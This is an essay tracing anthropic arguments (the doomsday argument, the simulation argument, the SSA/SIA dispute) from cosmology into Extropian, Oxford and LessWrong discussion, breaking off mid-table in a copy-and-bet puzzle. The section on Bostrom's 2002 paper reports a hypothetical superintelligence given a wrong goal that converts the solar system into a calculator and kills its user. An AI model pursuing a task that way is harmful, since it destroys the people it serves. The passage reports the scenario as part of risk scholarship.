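# How anthropic arguments entered rationalist and effective-altruist reasoning about AI

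## The doomsday argument, the simulation argument and the rules behind them

Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer at a particular place and time. Cosmologists and philosophers have developed it since the 1970s, mostly to infer things about planets, histories and futures we cannot see from the part of the universe we can. Brandon Carter, the cosmologist who coined the phrase "anthropic principle" in 1974, came to regret the name, according to *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, because the reasoning applies to observers in general and not only to humans. It has no connection with the AI company Anthropic.

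The method later spread outside universities to readers of LessWrong, a forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and to members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in both groups worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, especially from AI. Three anthropic arguments seemed to bear on that worry. The doomsday argument makes a short human future look more likely. The simulation argument makes it a serious possibility that our world is a computer program. The anthropic shadow argument gives people reason to doubt that having survived so far should reassure them.

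### Observation selection effects

Suppose you catch a hundred fish in a pond, using a net with holes wide enough for any fish shorter than six inches to swim through. Every fish you catch will be longer than six inches whether or not the pond holds smaller ones, so the catch is no evidence that the pond has no small fish. The astronomer Arthur Eddington used this example in 1939.

The observer's own existence can filter data in the same way as the net. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, calls the resulting distortion an observation selection effect: a bias that arises because only some states of the world could contain anyone to observe them. Take the fact that intelligent life evolved on Earth. It is tempting to infer that life evolves easily on planets like ours. However, anyone who asks the question must come from a planet where it did evolve, whether such planets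 are common or fantastically rare. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey of every alien in the cosmos, asking each whether intelligent life arose on its home planet. They would all answer yes, and we would still not know how easily life gets started. The inference comes back only for hypotheses on which life would probably have arisen nowhere at all, since our existence does count against those. (Some philosophers dispute even this much. On their view we need to explain why life arose on this particular planet, and a high general rate would make that more likely.)

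In the literature on extinction, the term "anthropic shadow" refers both to the catastrophes that we could not find in our past because we would not be here to look, and to the bias this gap is supposed to cause in estimates of risk. The Great Filter, another term from that literature, is whatever makes it very unlikely that a given star produces a civilisation that spreads through space.

### Two rules and a coin toss

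The fishing net example needs no special theory. Cases where you do not know which observer you are, or how many observers exist, are harder, and philosophers have proposed two competing rules for them.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who actually exist in some set, called your reference class. Bostrom motivates the rule with a dungeon of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with a prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If all the prisoners bet that way, ninety of them win. If they must all assign the same probability, any figure other than 90% would let a bookmaker offer them bets that lose them money as a group. The prisoners need not have been assigned to cells at random, because the 90% reflects only what each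 prisoner knows.

The observers also do not have to live at the same time. The philosopher John Leslie describes a thought experiment in which three people receive an emerald in one century and five thousand people receive one in a later century. If you hold an emerald and do not know the date, you should bet on the later century, because five thousand people would win that bet and only three would lose.

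The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds a further step, which is to treat worlds as more probable in proportion to how many observers in your situation they contain. This changes nothing in the dungeon, where the number of prisoners is fixed, but it changes a great deal when the number of observers is uncertain. The physicist Olum (2000) works through one such case, a thought experiment known as God's coin toss, under both rules in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*.

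God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone knows the set-up, and nobody can see into another room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Before you look at your room number, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? How confident should you be after you find that the number is 10 or lower?

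Bayes' rule is a method for updating the probability of a hypothesis on new evidence. The prior is the probability you gave the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, your new probability, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

Under SSA, waking up is no evidence about the coin, since there would be someone to wake up either way. You start at 50%. The room number is evidence, because a low number is certain on heads and has a chance of only 10 in 1,000 on tails:

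P(heads | low room) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.99

Under SIA, waking up already favours tails, because a hundred times as many people wake up on tails:

P(heads | you exist) = (0.5 × 10) / (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1,000) ≈ 0.01

The low room number then pulls the other way by the same factor of a hundred:

P(heads | you exist, low room) = (0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.5

SSA users therefore start at 50% and end at 99%, while SIA users start at 1% and end at 50%. A quicker way to reach the SIA answer is to notice that ten people sit in low-numbered rooms whichever way the coin lands. Both worlds therefore contain the same number of people in your situation, so the probability is the coin's original 50%.

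The dispute is about whether you might not have existed. Olum illustrates it by replacing God with an experimenter who has a very large pool of volunteers. In one design, she tosses the coin and then draws ten people for heads or a thousand for tails from the pool at random. If she picks you, that is strong evidence for tails, and everyone agrees that the SIA arithmetic is right. In the other design, she has promised you a place whatever happens and draws only your companions at random. Your presence is then no evidence of how the coin landed, and everyone agrees on the SSA arithmetic. Olum argues that creation must be like the random draw, because at most ten people can be guaranteed a place and God's coin toss treats everyone alike. Bostrom replies that you could never have learned that you did not exist. SIA would be the right rule if a messenger had picked one possible person out of all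 possible people and then checked whether that person was real. But only real people can treat themselves as a sample, so on his view your existence is not a surprise that needs explaining.

Neither reply seems to me to settle the matter, and none is needed when all the candidates exist.

 If God skipped the coin and created both groups, SSA and SIA would lead to the same odds.

### The doomsday argument

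One urn holds ten balls and another holds a million, each set numbered from 1 upwards. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random, and get number 7. The chance of drawing a 7 is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so you can be 99.999% sure that you have the small urn. The doomsday argument treats humanity as the urn and your place in the order of human births as the number on the ball.

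About 60 billion people have been born so far, so your birth rank is about 60 billion. Olum and Bostrom both simplify the future to two hypotheses: either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. Suppose that after considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and everything else, you give the smaller total a probability of 10% and the larger 90%.

Under SSA you are a random draw from all humans who ever live. The chance of any particular birth rank up to the total is then one divided by the total: 1 in 200 billion on the small total, 1 in 200 trillion on the large one. The likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of the small total. Setting the larger likelihood to 1 and the smaller to 0.001, Bayes' rule gives:

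P(small | rank) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.1 / 0.1009 ≈ 0.991

The argument has raised a 10% chance of a short future to 99% without any new facts about any threat. The starting probability matters less than one would expect. Bostrom starts at 5% and arrives at about 98%, and someone who starts at one in a thousand ends up at roughly even odds. The size of the longer future matters more, because the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two totals. If the larger total were 200 quadrillion, the ratio would be a million to one.

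Now add SIA. Your existence favours the large total by a factor of 1,000, since it contains 1,000 times as many people:

P(small | you exist) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000) ≈ 0.0001

Your birth rank then favours the small total by the same factor:

P(small | you exist, rank) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.001) = 0.1

The two factors cancel exactly, whatever totals and priors you choose, so your estimate returns to 10%. Under SIA, the risk of extinction depends only on ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and machines.

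The SSA result greatly lowers the probability of enormous futures, but it does little to separate an end in this century from an end several centuries later. A total of 200 billion births leaves 140 billion to come. With 12 billion people alive at a time, each living 80 years, there would be 150 million births a year, and the remaining 140 billion would take over nine centuries. If humanity ended a hundred years from now, the total would be around 75 billion, and the likelihood ratio between that and 200 billion is less than three. The result is therefore not a forecast of imminent disaster. Leslie, who did most to develop the argument, also stressed that it only shifts probabilities. Someone very confident of a long future may remain fairly confident afterwards, and he hoped that people who accepted the shift would work harder to reduce the risks.

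Some quick objections to the doomsday argument fail. One is that you know far more about yourself than your birth rank, so you are hardly a random human, but Bostrom answers that a ball drawn at random is still a random draw however closely you examine it afterwards. If you did not know the populations of Sweden and the United States, finding that you were Swedish would be some evidence that Sweden was the larger country, and also learning your employer and your genome would not weaken that evidence. Another objection is that you could not have been anyone else, such as a sixteenth-century peasant, but the self-sampling assumption (SSA) is a rule for assigning probabilities and does not require that you could have been.

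The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version in 1993 that does not use priors. If you are at a random point in the sequence of human births, there is a 95% chance that you are not in the first or last 2.5% of it. The number of births still to come would then be between 1/39 and 39 times the number so far, or between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion. Bostrom objects that the method ignores everything else we know. Gott also applied it to Stonehenge, but a terrorist planning to blow up the monument tonight should not estimate its future from its age. We likewise have plenty of other information about humanity's prospects. Leslie's version avoids this problem because it includes an explicit prior.

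### The simulation argument

In 2003 Bostrom published a second argument that works by counting observers. It concerns technologically mature, or "posthuman", civilisations, which would have vastly more computing power than ours and could use it to simulate people like their own ancestors, in enough detail that the simulated people were conscious. Its conclusion, which Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, also sets out, is that at least one of these statements is true:

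1. Civilisations like ours almost never survive to reach maturity.
2. Mature civilisations almost never run a significant number of simulations of their ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument rests on a fraction. Let f_P be the share of civilisations at our stage that reach maturity, f_I the share of mature civilisations that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number of simulations that each of those runs. Assume that a simulation contains about as many people as a real history up to maturity. Then for every real history there are f_P × f_I × N simulated ones, and the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is:

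f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity, one in a hundred of those runs simulations, and each of these runs a million, there are on average 100 simulations per civilisation. Then 100/101 of the people with experiences like ours, or about 99%, are simulated. If both shares are one in ten thousand instead, the average is 0.01 and the simulated fraction falls to about 1%. Bostrom expected the number of simulations run by each such civilisation to be enormous, so the fraction could be small only if very close to zero civilisations survived, or very close to zero of the survivors wanted to run simulations.

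We move from the fraction to a belief about ourselves by the same reasoning the prisoners used about their cells. If 99% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing in your experience tells you which group you are in, you should be 99% confident that you are simulated. Once the fraction is fixed, this step works under SIA, and also under SSA if the reference class includes both simulated and unsimulated people. The argument does not show which of the three statements is true, so someone who finds it absurd to be living in a simulation has to assign more probability to early extinction or to a lack of interest in simulating anyone.

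### Objections to each rule

The standard objection to SSA is that its results depend on the choice of reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Rocks are plainly excluded because they cannot wonder which room they are in. Bostrom lists harder cases, including gifted chimpanzees, Neanderthals, people who cannot follow the reasoning, and superintelligent computers. Olum shows the effect of this choice with an example in which God tosses a coin. On heads, God creates ten humans in the first ten rooms. On tails, God creates the same ten humans and puts 990 chimpanzees in the remaining rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. If chimpanzees belong to your reference class, you were unlikely to be in a low-numbered room on tails, so you should be 99% confident of heads. If they don't, you were certain to be in one either way, so your confidence should be 50%. Your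 confidence in heads therefore depends on whether chimpanzees are intelligent enough to be in your reference class, even though you know you are not a chimpanzee.

The doomsday argument leaves it unclear who counts among the 200 trillion. If our descendants become machine minds outside our reference class, or hand over to them, civilisation could last for millions of years with a total of 200 billion "humans". Leslie thought this mattered little because he considered it unlikely that human thought could be moved into machines within the next few centuries. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that many people who had thought seriously about the question expected machines with human-level thought before 2050.

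Bostrom shows that a reference class limited to observers with exactly your evidence is too narrow. Suppose one theory implies that there are two people with black beards and one with a white beard, while a rival theory, equally probable beforehand, implies one black beard and two white. If all three people are in your reference class, finding that you have a black beard favours the first theory by two to one, as it should. If only black-bearded people are in it, you were certain to find a black beard on either theory, so you learn nothing. Astronomical observations would be equally uninformative, because in a large enough universe somebody makes every possible observation.

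A wide class also has strange consequences. In an example Olum adapts from Bostrom, a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding and doing great damage on Earth without killing everyone. We resolve to colonise space if it explodes and not otherwise, and the colonies would multiply the total number of humans by a thousand. The doomsday calculation then lowers the probability of the explosion from 90% to under 1%, even if the star has already exploded and the light has not reached us yet. Few people will believe that a resolution on Earth can do this. Bostrom tried to avoid both extremes by applying SSA to moments of an observer's life instead of whole lives, and by letting the reference class differ from one moment to another. On this theory the doomsday argument is inconclusive, because one may reasonably use a class that does not produce it. He suspected that the choice of class would always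 be partly subjective.

SIA avoids the doomsday shift, but it strongly favours theories with more observers. Bostrom objects to this bias with a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, which their evidence favours equally. One implies that the cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers, the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, since the more populous theory is already a trillion times more likely to be true. Under SIA the philosopher is right. In the doomsday calculation, birth rank cancelled the shift towards larger populations, but it cannot do so here because nobody knows their place in the order of all observers in the cosmos. If one theory made the universe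 infinite, with infinitely many observers, SIA would make that theory certain.

Defenders of SIA reply partly by criticizing SSA. Olum thinks SSA has an odd jump. Suppose a coin toss creates ten billion people on tails and some smaller number on heads. Under SSA, before you look at your room number, your confidence in heads is 50% whether heads would create a billion people or just one, but zero if heads would create nobody. Under SIA, your confidence declines smoothly to zero as the number of people created on heads does. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, an Oxford thesis on philosophical problems for effective altruists, argues that SIA is the better rule overall and that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher conclusion.

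Neither rule is generally accepted, and some people who work with these arguments want to replace both. Xu works out the consequences of SIA without endorsing it, and prefers approaches closer to Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which asks what all your copies should do instead of which copy you are. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a third rule, which multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of picking that person at random from all observers. A large population raises the first factor and lowers the second. Their example is a woman who has spent her life in a cell and knows that she is Welsh, but knows nothing about how many people live in Wales or the United States. If she began with every split of the population between the two countries equally likely, her Welsh birth should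 raise her confidence that Wales is the larger from 50% to 75%, but it is no evidence about the total population. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect such conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. They support this with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work.

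## From cosmology to the first papers on existential risk, 1983 to 2008

### Carter, Gott and Leslie

Brandon Carter worked out the doomsday argument in the early 1980s but did not publish it. The talk he published, *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), is about the past. Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years to produce a scientific civilisation, and the Sun can keep conditions here suitable for about 10 billion. Carter found it odd that the figures are so close, since nothing connects the burning of stars with the pace of evolution. If evolution typically needed far less than 10 billion years to produce people like us, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically needed far more, most suns would burn out before anyone evolved, and the few civilisations that arose would usually do so after a good part of the available time had passed.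 Humans appeared about that late, so Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are extremely rare.

In the discussion after the talk, W. H. McCrea of the University of Sussex asked what part catastrophes played in this scheme. Carter answered that he had meant only slow astronomical and geological limits. He added that a man-made ecological disaster "might well be discussed with reference to the anthropic principle", but he did not pursue the idea.

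*The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, gives the argument's history. John Leslie heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler and in 1989 became the first to set it out clearly in print. Richard Gott arrived at his version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

Gott added a rule for estimating how long almost anything will last. It gives a 50% chance that a thing will last for between a third of its present age and three times its present age. The Berlin Wall was eight years old when he visited it in 1969, so the rule gave it a 50% chance of lasting another 2.7 to 24 years, and it came down 20 years later. Gott also put the chance that humans will colonise the galaxy at about one in a billion, because colonists would outnumber everyone born so far by at least a billion to one. The rule ignores what else we know about a thing, and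 Bostrom explains another flaw in the same chapter. A structure that stands for a long time is more likely to be there when a tourist arrives, so finding it still standing is some evidence that it is durable.

Leslie added explicit priors and a practical purpose. In *The End of the World* (1996), as quoted in *Doomsday* (2019), he asked readers to be reluctant to believe that they are among the earliest 0.001% of all humans. He wanted people who accepted this to push for nuclear disarmament, a warning system for asteroids, care with high-energy physics experiments, and plans for dealing with weapons made by nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Bostrom similarly argued in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* that the argument could make work on such threats seem more urgent, because lowering the prior probability of an early end also lowers the posterior probability.

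However, the posterior falls by fewer percentage points than the prior. With the two totals from the previous section, a prior of 10% for the short future became a posterior of 99.1%. If hard work cut the prior to 5%, the posterior would be 98.1%. The chance of the long future would roughly double, but only from 0.9% to 1.9%.

A reviewer in the London Review of Books, in *apocalypse not just now*, called the doomsday argument a case study in "probabilistic illusion". Carter's own reasoning may have been more modest than the popular version with urns and numbered balls. McCutcheon (2018), in *What, Precisely, is Carter's Doomsday Argument?*, reconstructs it from Carter's published work as an argument that can't move you outside the range of chances you started with. If you thought the true chance of doom was between 10% and 30%, it could move you towards 30% but never to 99%.

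### The transhumanist mailing lists

Bostrom wrote his first long paper on the subject, *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996), in the year Leslie's book came out. It soon reached the Extropians, an email list for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. In January 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai invited the list's readers to join a new one, "everything", about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) suggested three papers as a basis for discussion, listing Bostrom's first. Dai's proposed topics included whether, before observing anything, we should expect the universe to contain infinitely many observers.

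In August 1998, the economist Robin Hanson, who set out the Great Filter idea in an essay that year, took up the doomsday argument on the Extropians list. Hal Finney, another member, had written that he kept thinking he had refuted the argument, then finding it was harder than it seemed. In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, Hanson (1998) reported that he had spent the previous 24 hours on it, reading Leslie's book and Bostrom's paper among other things, and had come out "pretty negative".

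One of Hanson's objections was that the argument predicts change, not necessarily doom, because our descendants might become too different from us to count. Bostrom answered the next day that this might be right, depending on the reference class, but that it "poses problems for those who hope to personally survive into the posthuman world", as many of the list's readers did. In a 2011 draft, *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, Carter wrote that he preferred the name "finitude" to "doomsday" because a gradual fall in population would fit the argument as well as a sudden end.

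Hanson also thought the effect was usually small. He cited a calculation by Jonathan Oliver and Kevin Korb in which every total population up to some limit is equally likely beforehand, and learning your birth rank cuts the expected total by less than a factor of ten. Bostrom replied that this holds only for certain limits, since the factor grows with the logarithm of the limit. If the limit is 200 trillion people, for example, learning that your birth rank is 60 billion cuts the expected total from 100 trillion to about 25 trillion. For a tenfold cut, the limit would have to be roughly 500 million times your birth rank. But the change in the expected total understates the effect. In the same example, the probability that fewer than 200 billion people will ever live rises from 0.1% to about 15%.

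### Hanson's criticism of the doomsday argument

Hanson developed his main objection, to the argument's use of prior probabilities, two weeks later in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument* (1998). Supporters asked people to imagine forgetting when in history they lived, giving extinction its usual probability, and then learning their birth rank. Hanson replied that an amnesiac should not start from the usual probability. Suppose you wake up with a hangover in a hotel room, knowing only that you are a musician on tour. One musician in four has a lasting career, but those who do spend three times as many nights in hotels as the others. Half of all hotel nights therefore belong to musicians with lasting careers, so your chance of being one of them is 50%, not 25%.

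In the same way, someone who knows only that they are alive should expect a larger human population than someone who has no idea whether people ever existed. This reasoning is the self-indication assumption (SIA), which Hanson had endorsed in his earlier post. It cancels the doomsday shift. In *Doomsday Closing Argument* (1998), a message to the list, he granted that an amnesiac who learned they were early in history should become gloomier, but noted that he did not have amnesia himself.

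He also built a toy model of a tiny world with four equally likely histories. In the first, humans never evolve. In the second, humanity dies out almost at once. In the third, it takes over from the other animals and then dies out. In the fourth, it develops into posthumans who spread everywhere. Each history with humans contains exactly one at a certain moment, and you are that human. Ordinary reasoning rules out the history without humans and leaves a one in three chance of early extinction. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), your chance of being that particular human is one divided by the size of the reference class. The table shows the size of the class in each history, and the resulting probability of early extinction, for three choices of class.

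| History | Humans | Humans and posthumans | Humans, posthumans and monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Later extinction | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spread as posthumans | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Probability of early extinction | 60% | 68% | 32% |

The 68% comes from 1 / (1 + 1/3 + 1/7). Hanson printed 72%, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Adding monkeys removes the doomsday effect, because in this model the monkeys flourish if humans die out early.

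Hanson disliked that the result depended on who counts as "like us". He suspected that people draw the line to flatter themselves, as graduates do when they define "educated" as having at least their own level of schooling. He also thought the approach made sense only on a religious picture in which souls wait for God to assign them bodies. He proposed instead that "I" could have been at any place and time in the model, including one that holds only a rock. Each of the three histories with humans then has one position that matches what you know, so the probability returns to one in three.

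Bostrom could make no sense of this. He wrote on 28 August that in a world with one apple and one pear, there is no fact about whether you are the apple and I am the pear. Hanson acknowledged that his alternative also has SIA's problem with infinite universes. If nobody could solve that problem, he said, he would rather go back to ordinary forecasting, which does not ask who "I" might have been. The two were closer on the practical conclusion. Bostrom did not think the doomsday argument showed that doom was likely soon, "or maybe even ever", and called its name misleading. He valued it as a constraint on which pictures of the future are plausible.

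Few people seem to have known about the exchange at first. An economics blog reposted the criticism as *Robin Hanson crushes the Doomsday Argument* (2007) and said that most readers would not know it.

In 1999 Dai posed another puzzle to the Extropians. In a universe of twenty people, ten have the numbers 0 to 9, one each, and the other ten all have the same number, a digit of pi that nobody can calculate. You see only your own number. Bostrom agreed that, under SSA, you should guess that the digit is your own number. You would be right 55% of the time, because eleven of the twenty people have the correct digit. But Dai objected that SSA breaks down in an infinite universe, since he could not be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers.

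By 2001 Dai was proposing, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, to do without such probabilities. To decide whether to take a bet on a coin, you would ask what would happen if every copy of you, in every possible world, made the same choice. Jacques Mallah, a critic on the list, replied that you still need to know how much weight to give the copies who saw heads against those who saw tails. Dai later brought this approach to LessWrong. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists his posts to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003, to SL4 (a list that Yudkowsky founded for discussing advanced AI and other radical technologies) from 2002 to 2008, and to LessWrong from 2009.

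### Bostrom's "Existential Risks"

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) was the first paper to bring anthropic arguments and AI together under the heading of existential risk. Bostrom thanked Hanson, Leslie, Olum and the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković in the acknowledgements. He sorted the ways humanity could lose its future into four groups, and called the sudden extinctions "bangs". He ranked these roughly by probability, as a starting point for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we are living in. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, ahead of engineered diseases.

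Bostrom expected readers to find the simulation entry frivolous. He kept it because he knew of no refutation of the simulation argument, and thought it would be dishonest to leave out a way of dying merely because it sounded odd. People living in a simulation could be switched off at any time, either because of something they had done or for reasons that had nothing to do with them. (Hanson wrote an essay in 2001 on how to behave if this might be our situation.)

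The AI entry does not use anthropic reasoning. Bostrom wrote that we might mistakenly give a superintelligence the wrong goal. In his example, we ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He referred readers to a 2001 work by Yudkowsky on "Friendly AI" for further analysis. He also wanted superintelligence to come early, because it could help with other dangers, including nanotechnology.

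Later in the paper Bostrom distinguished two ways of estimating the total risk. The direct way is to add up the probabilities of particular disasters. The indirect way uses general facts about our situation, among which he included the Fermi paradox, observation selection effects, the simulation argument and possible psychological biases. He wrote that setting the probability of an existential disaster "lower than 25% would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no date by which the disaster would have to happen.

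Bostrom did not say how much of the 25% came from each source, and there is no calculation behind it. His comments on the indirect arguments suggest that most of them contributed little. He mentioned the doomsday argument only to say that applying it to our actual case would be a mistake. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, would be alarming if the Great Filter lay ahead of us. But Bostrom thought that several steps in our evolutionary past could be improbable enough to explain the silence, so the paradox gave at most "subtle hints" about our prospects. He added that finding independently evolved life on another planet would be bad news. Because of observation selection, our survival so far could not reassure us much. Taking this further would require solving the reference class problem, which he said had not been solved.

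The simulation argument mattered more. It was the third item in Bostrom's list of possible extinctions, and he considered it pessimistic because it rules out many of the futures we might hope for. But he based his claim that the worst risks come from advanced technology on "direct considerations", and left open whether the indirect ones supported it. Rejecting every anthropic argument in the paper would still leave the AI entry and most of the reasons to worry about nanotechnology, war and disease. His case for acting did not depend on the 25% figure either, since he thought that even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention with so much at stake.

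### Oxford and the 2008 volume

In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which gave researchers a place to study these subjects together. That year he and the cosmologist Max Tegmark published a paper on what we can infer from our survival about disasters that could destroy the planet. Stuart Armstrong later worked at FHI on both anthropics and AI safety. The institute also brought these ideas to the press. In *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity*, a Popular Science writer listed nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in, and called the last a "personal favorite".

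Bostrom and Ćirković were writing together about anthropic reasoning by 2000. In their 2003 reply to Olum, which is in the *Anthropic Preprint Archive* on Bostrom's website, they argued against SIA. In 2008 they edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of essays by specialists. Ćirković's chapter on observation selection effects covers the doomsday argument, the Fermi paradox and the simulation argument. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters, one on the biases that distort judgement of large risks and one on AI.

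By then the same few people had been reading, thanking and publishing one another for a decade, and someone who bought the book for one of these subjects would have come across the others. They could have influenced one another, but Yudkowsky's chapter on AI does not depend on Ćirković's. Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly imagine an AI as having human motives, that its makers could fail to give it the goals they intended, and that it might improve itself very quickly. None of these claims relies on an assumption about how many observers exist or which of them we are.

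## LessWrong recasts the puzzles as problems of decision, 2008 to 2013

### The collider that kept failing

In September 2008 a mechanical fault shut down the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, before it had collided any particles. A few people had feared that its collisions would destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole. After the breakdown some commenters joked that the anthropic principle explained it, because nobody would be left to discuss the machine if it had worked. Yudkowsky (2008) treated the joke as a probability problem in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* He posted it on a blog he shared with Robin Hanson, some months before he founded LessWrong.

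Yudkowsky asked how many times the collider would have to fail before readers considered an anthropic explanation. A commenter, Z. M. Davis, calculated that it would take thirteen failures. Davis started with odds of a billion to one against the collider being deadly and assumed that a harmless collider would fail on one attempt in five. Anyone still alive after an attempt with a deadly collider must have seen it fail, so Davis gave failure a probability of nearly 1 if the collider was deadly. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the collider is deadly by five. Since 5 to the power of 13 is about 1.2 billion, thirteen failures bring the odds to roughly even. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, FHI, did a similar calculation that allowed for sabotage and got about thirty.

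Two other commenters, Benja Fallenstein and one who signed as simon, argued that the failures were not evidence, because a magnet is as likely to break in a deadly collider as in a harmless one. Fallenstein imagined a prison with 10,000 inmates. Each morning the guards pick nine-tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away, and nobody knows whether they are freed or shot. On the fourth morning you are the only one left. This outcome is very unlikely, but it is equally unlikely whether the others were freed or shot, so it is not evidence of what happened to them.

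This is the dispute between the self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) again. Across a vast number of parallel histories, each with thirteen attempts to run the collider, the number with thirteen failures is the same whether or not the machine is deadly. Under SIA, the odds depend on that number, so they stay at a billion to one. Under SSA, they depend on the share of surviving observers who have seen thirteen failures, which is all of them if the machine is deadly and only one in 1.2 billion if it is harmless. That gives Davis's answer. Yudkowsky admitted to using SSA without SIA, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." Hanson, who had argued for SIA on the Extropians list ten years earlier, sided with Fallenstein.

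Yudkowsky had also asked whether, if the collider had failed a hundred times, people would keep it switched on and fire it only after a nuclear terrorist attack or an economic crash, so that the only survivors were in histories without such a disaster. Scott Alexander, who then wrote as Yvain, said no, because firing the machine would kill everyone in the history with the attack and do nothing for people in the other histories, who were never going to be attacked. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, compared the plan to shooting yourself in the head when someone steps on your foot. Alexander's answer does not depend on choosing between SSA and SIA, because he compared what happens to everybody under each plan.

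One reader asked whether we could infer, from nobody having yet built a superhuman AI, that building one would wipe out humanity. Carl Shulman, who worked on risks from AI, answered only "No" some years later. Fallenstein's reasoning supports him, because superhuman AI was hard to build and would have been just as hard to build if it were harmless.

### A lottery for copied minds

In 2009 Yudkowsky posted a harder puzzle on LessWrong, which he called the anthropic trilemma. Suppose your mind is a program that a computer can pause, copy and merge. You buy a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning and pause yourself before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them all for ten seconds to see the winning message, and merges them back into one. If it loses, you wake up without being copied.

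If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of one billionth times a trillion, or 1,000, against about 1 for losing. You should then be 99.9% confident of seeing that you have won, even though the odds of the draw are still one in a billion.

Yudkowsky disliked all the possible solutions. One was to accept that people can choose what they will experience by copying themselves at the right moment. Another, which Bostrom suggested to him, was that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the ordinary rule for combining probabilities, because anyone who has won at five seconds will still have won at fifteen. A third was to deny that it means anything to expect to be one future person and not another. Yudkowsky could not believe that either, because he did not think a selfish person could calmly jump off a cliff on the grounds that somebody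 else would hit the ground.

He also considered the idea that identical copies add no weight. But each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merger, and the trick would work again. Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random movements of matter and have false memories, pose another problem. In a large enough universe, some such brain has exactly your present experiences. If the number of copies makes no difference, it is hard to say why you should think you are one of the ordinary people with those experiences.

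*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011) lists some of the replies. One forum member argued that expecting to be a particular future person is a habit suited to everyday life, and that we have no reason to think it will work for copied minds. Wei Dai agreed that the habit evolved, and he had given up on probabilities of future experience after years of trying to make sense of them. But he saw a problem with dropping them, because much of what people want concerns their own future experiences, and he knew of no obvious way to restate those wants without the idea of expecting to be someone.

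### Twenty copies and one bet

Yudkowsky's other 2009 puzzle, posted as "Outlawing Anthropics", has a definite answer. Someone looks up a binary digit of pi that you do not know, uses it as a fair coin, and makes twenty copies of you. On heads, eighteen copies wake in green rooms and two in red. On tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red.

You wake in a green room. On heads, 18 of the 20 copies see green, and on tails 2 of the 20 do, so:

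P(heads | green) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

SSA and SIA both give this answer, because the number of copies is twenty either way.

The experimenter now asks everyone in a green room the same question. If they all say yes, he will pay $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. The copies cannot talk to one another, but they are identical, so they will give the same answer. For anyone who doubts this, Yudkowsky added a $50 penalty for everyone if the answers conflict. You are assumed to care equally about all the copies.

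| Coin | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if the green rooms say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
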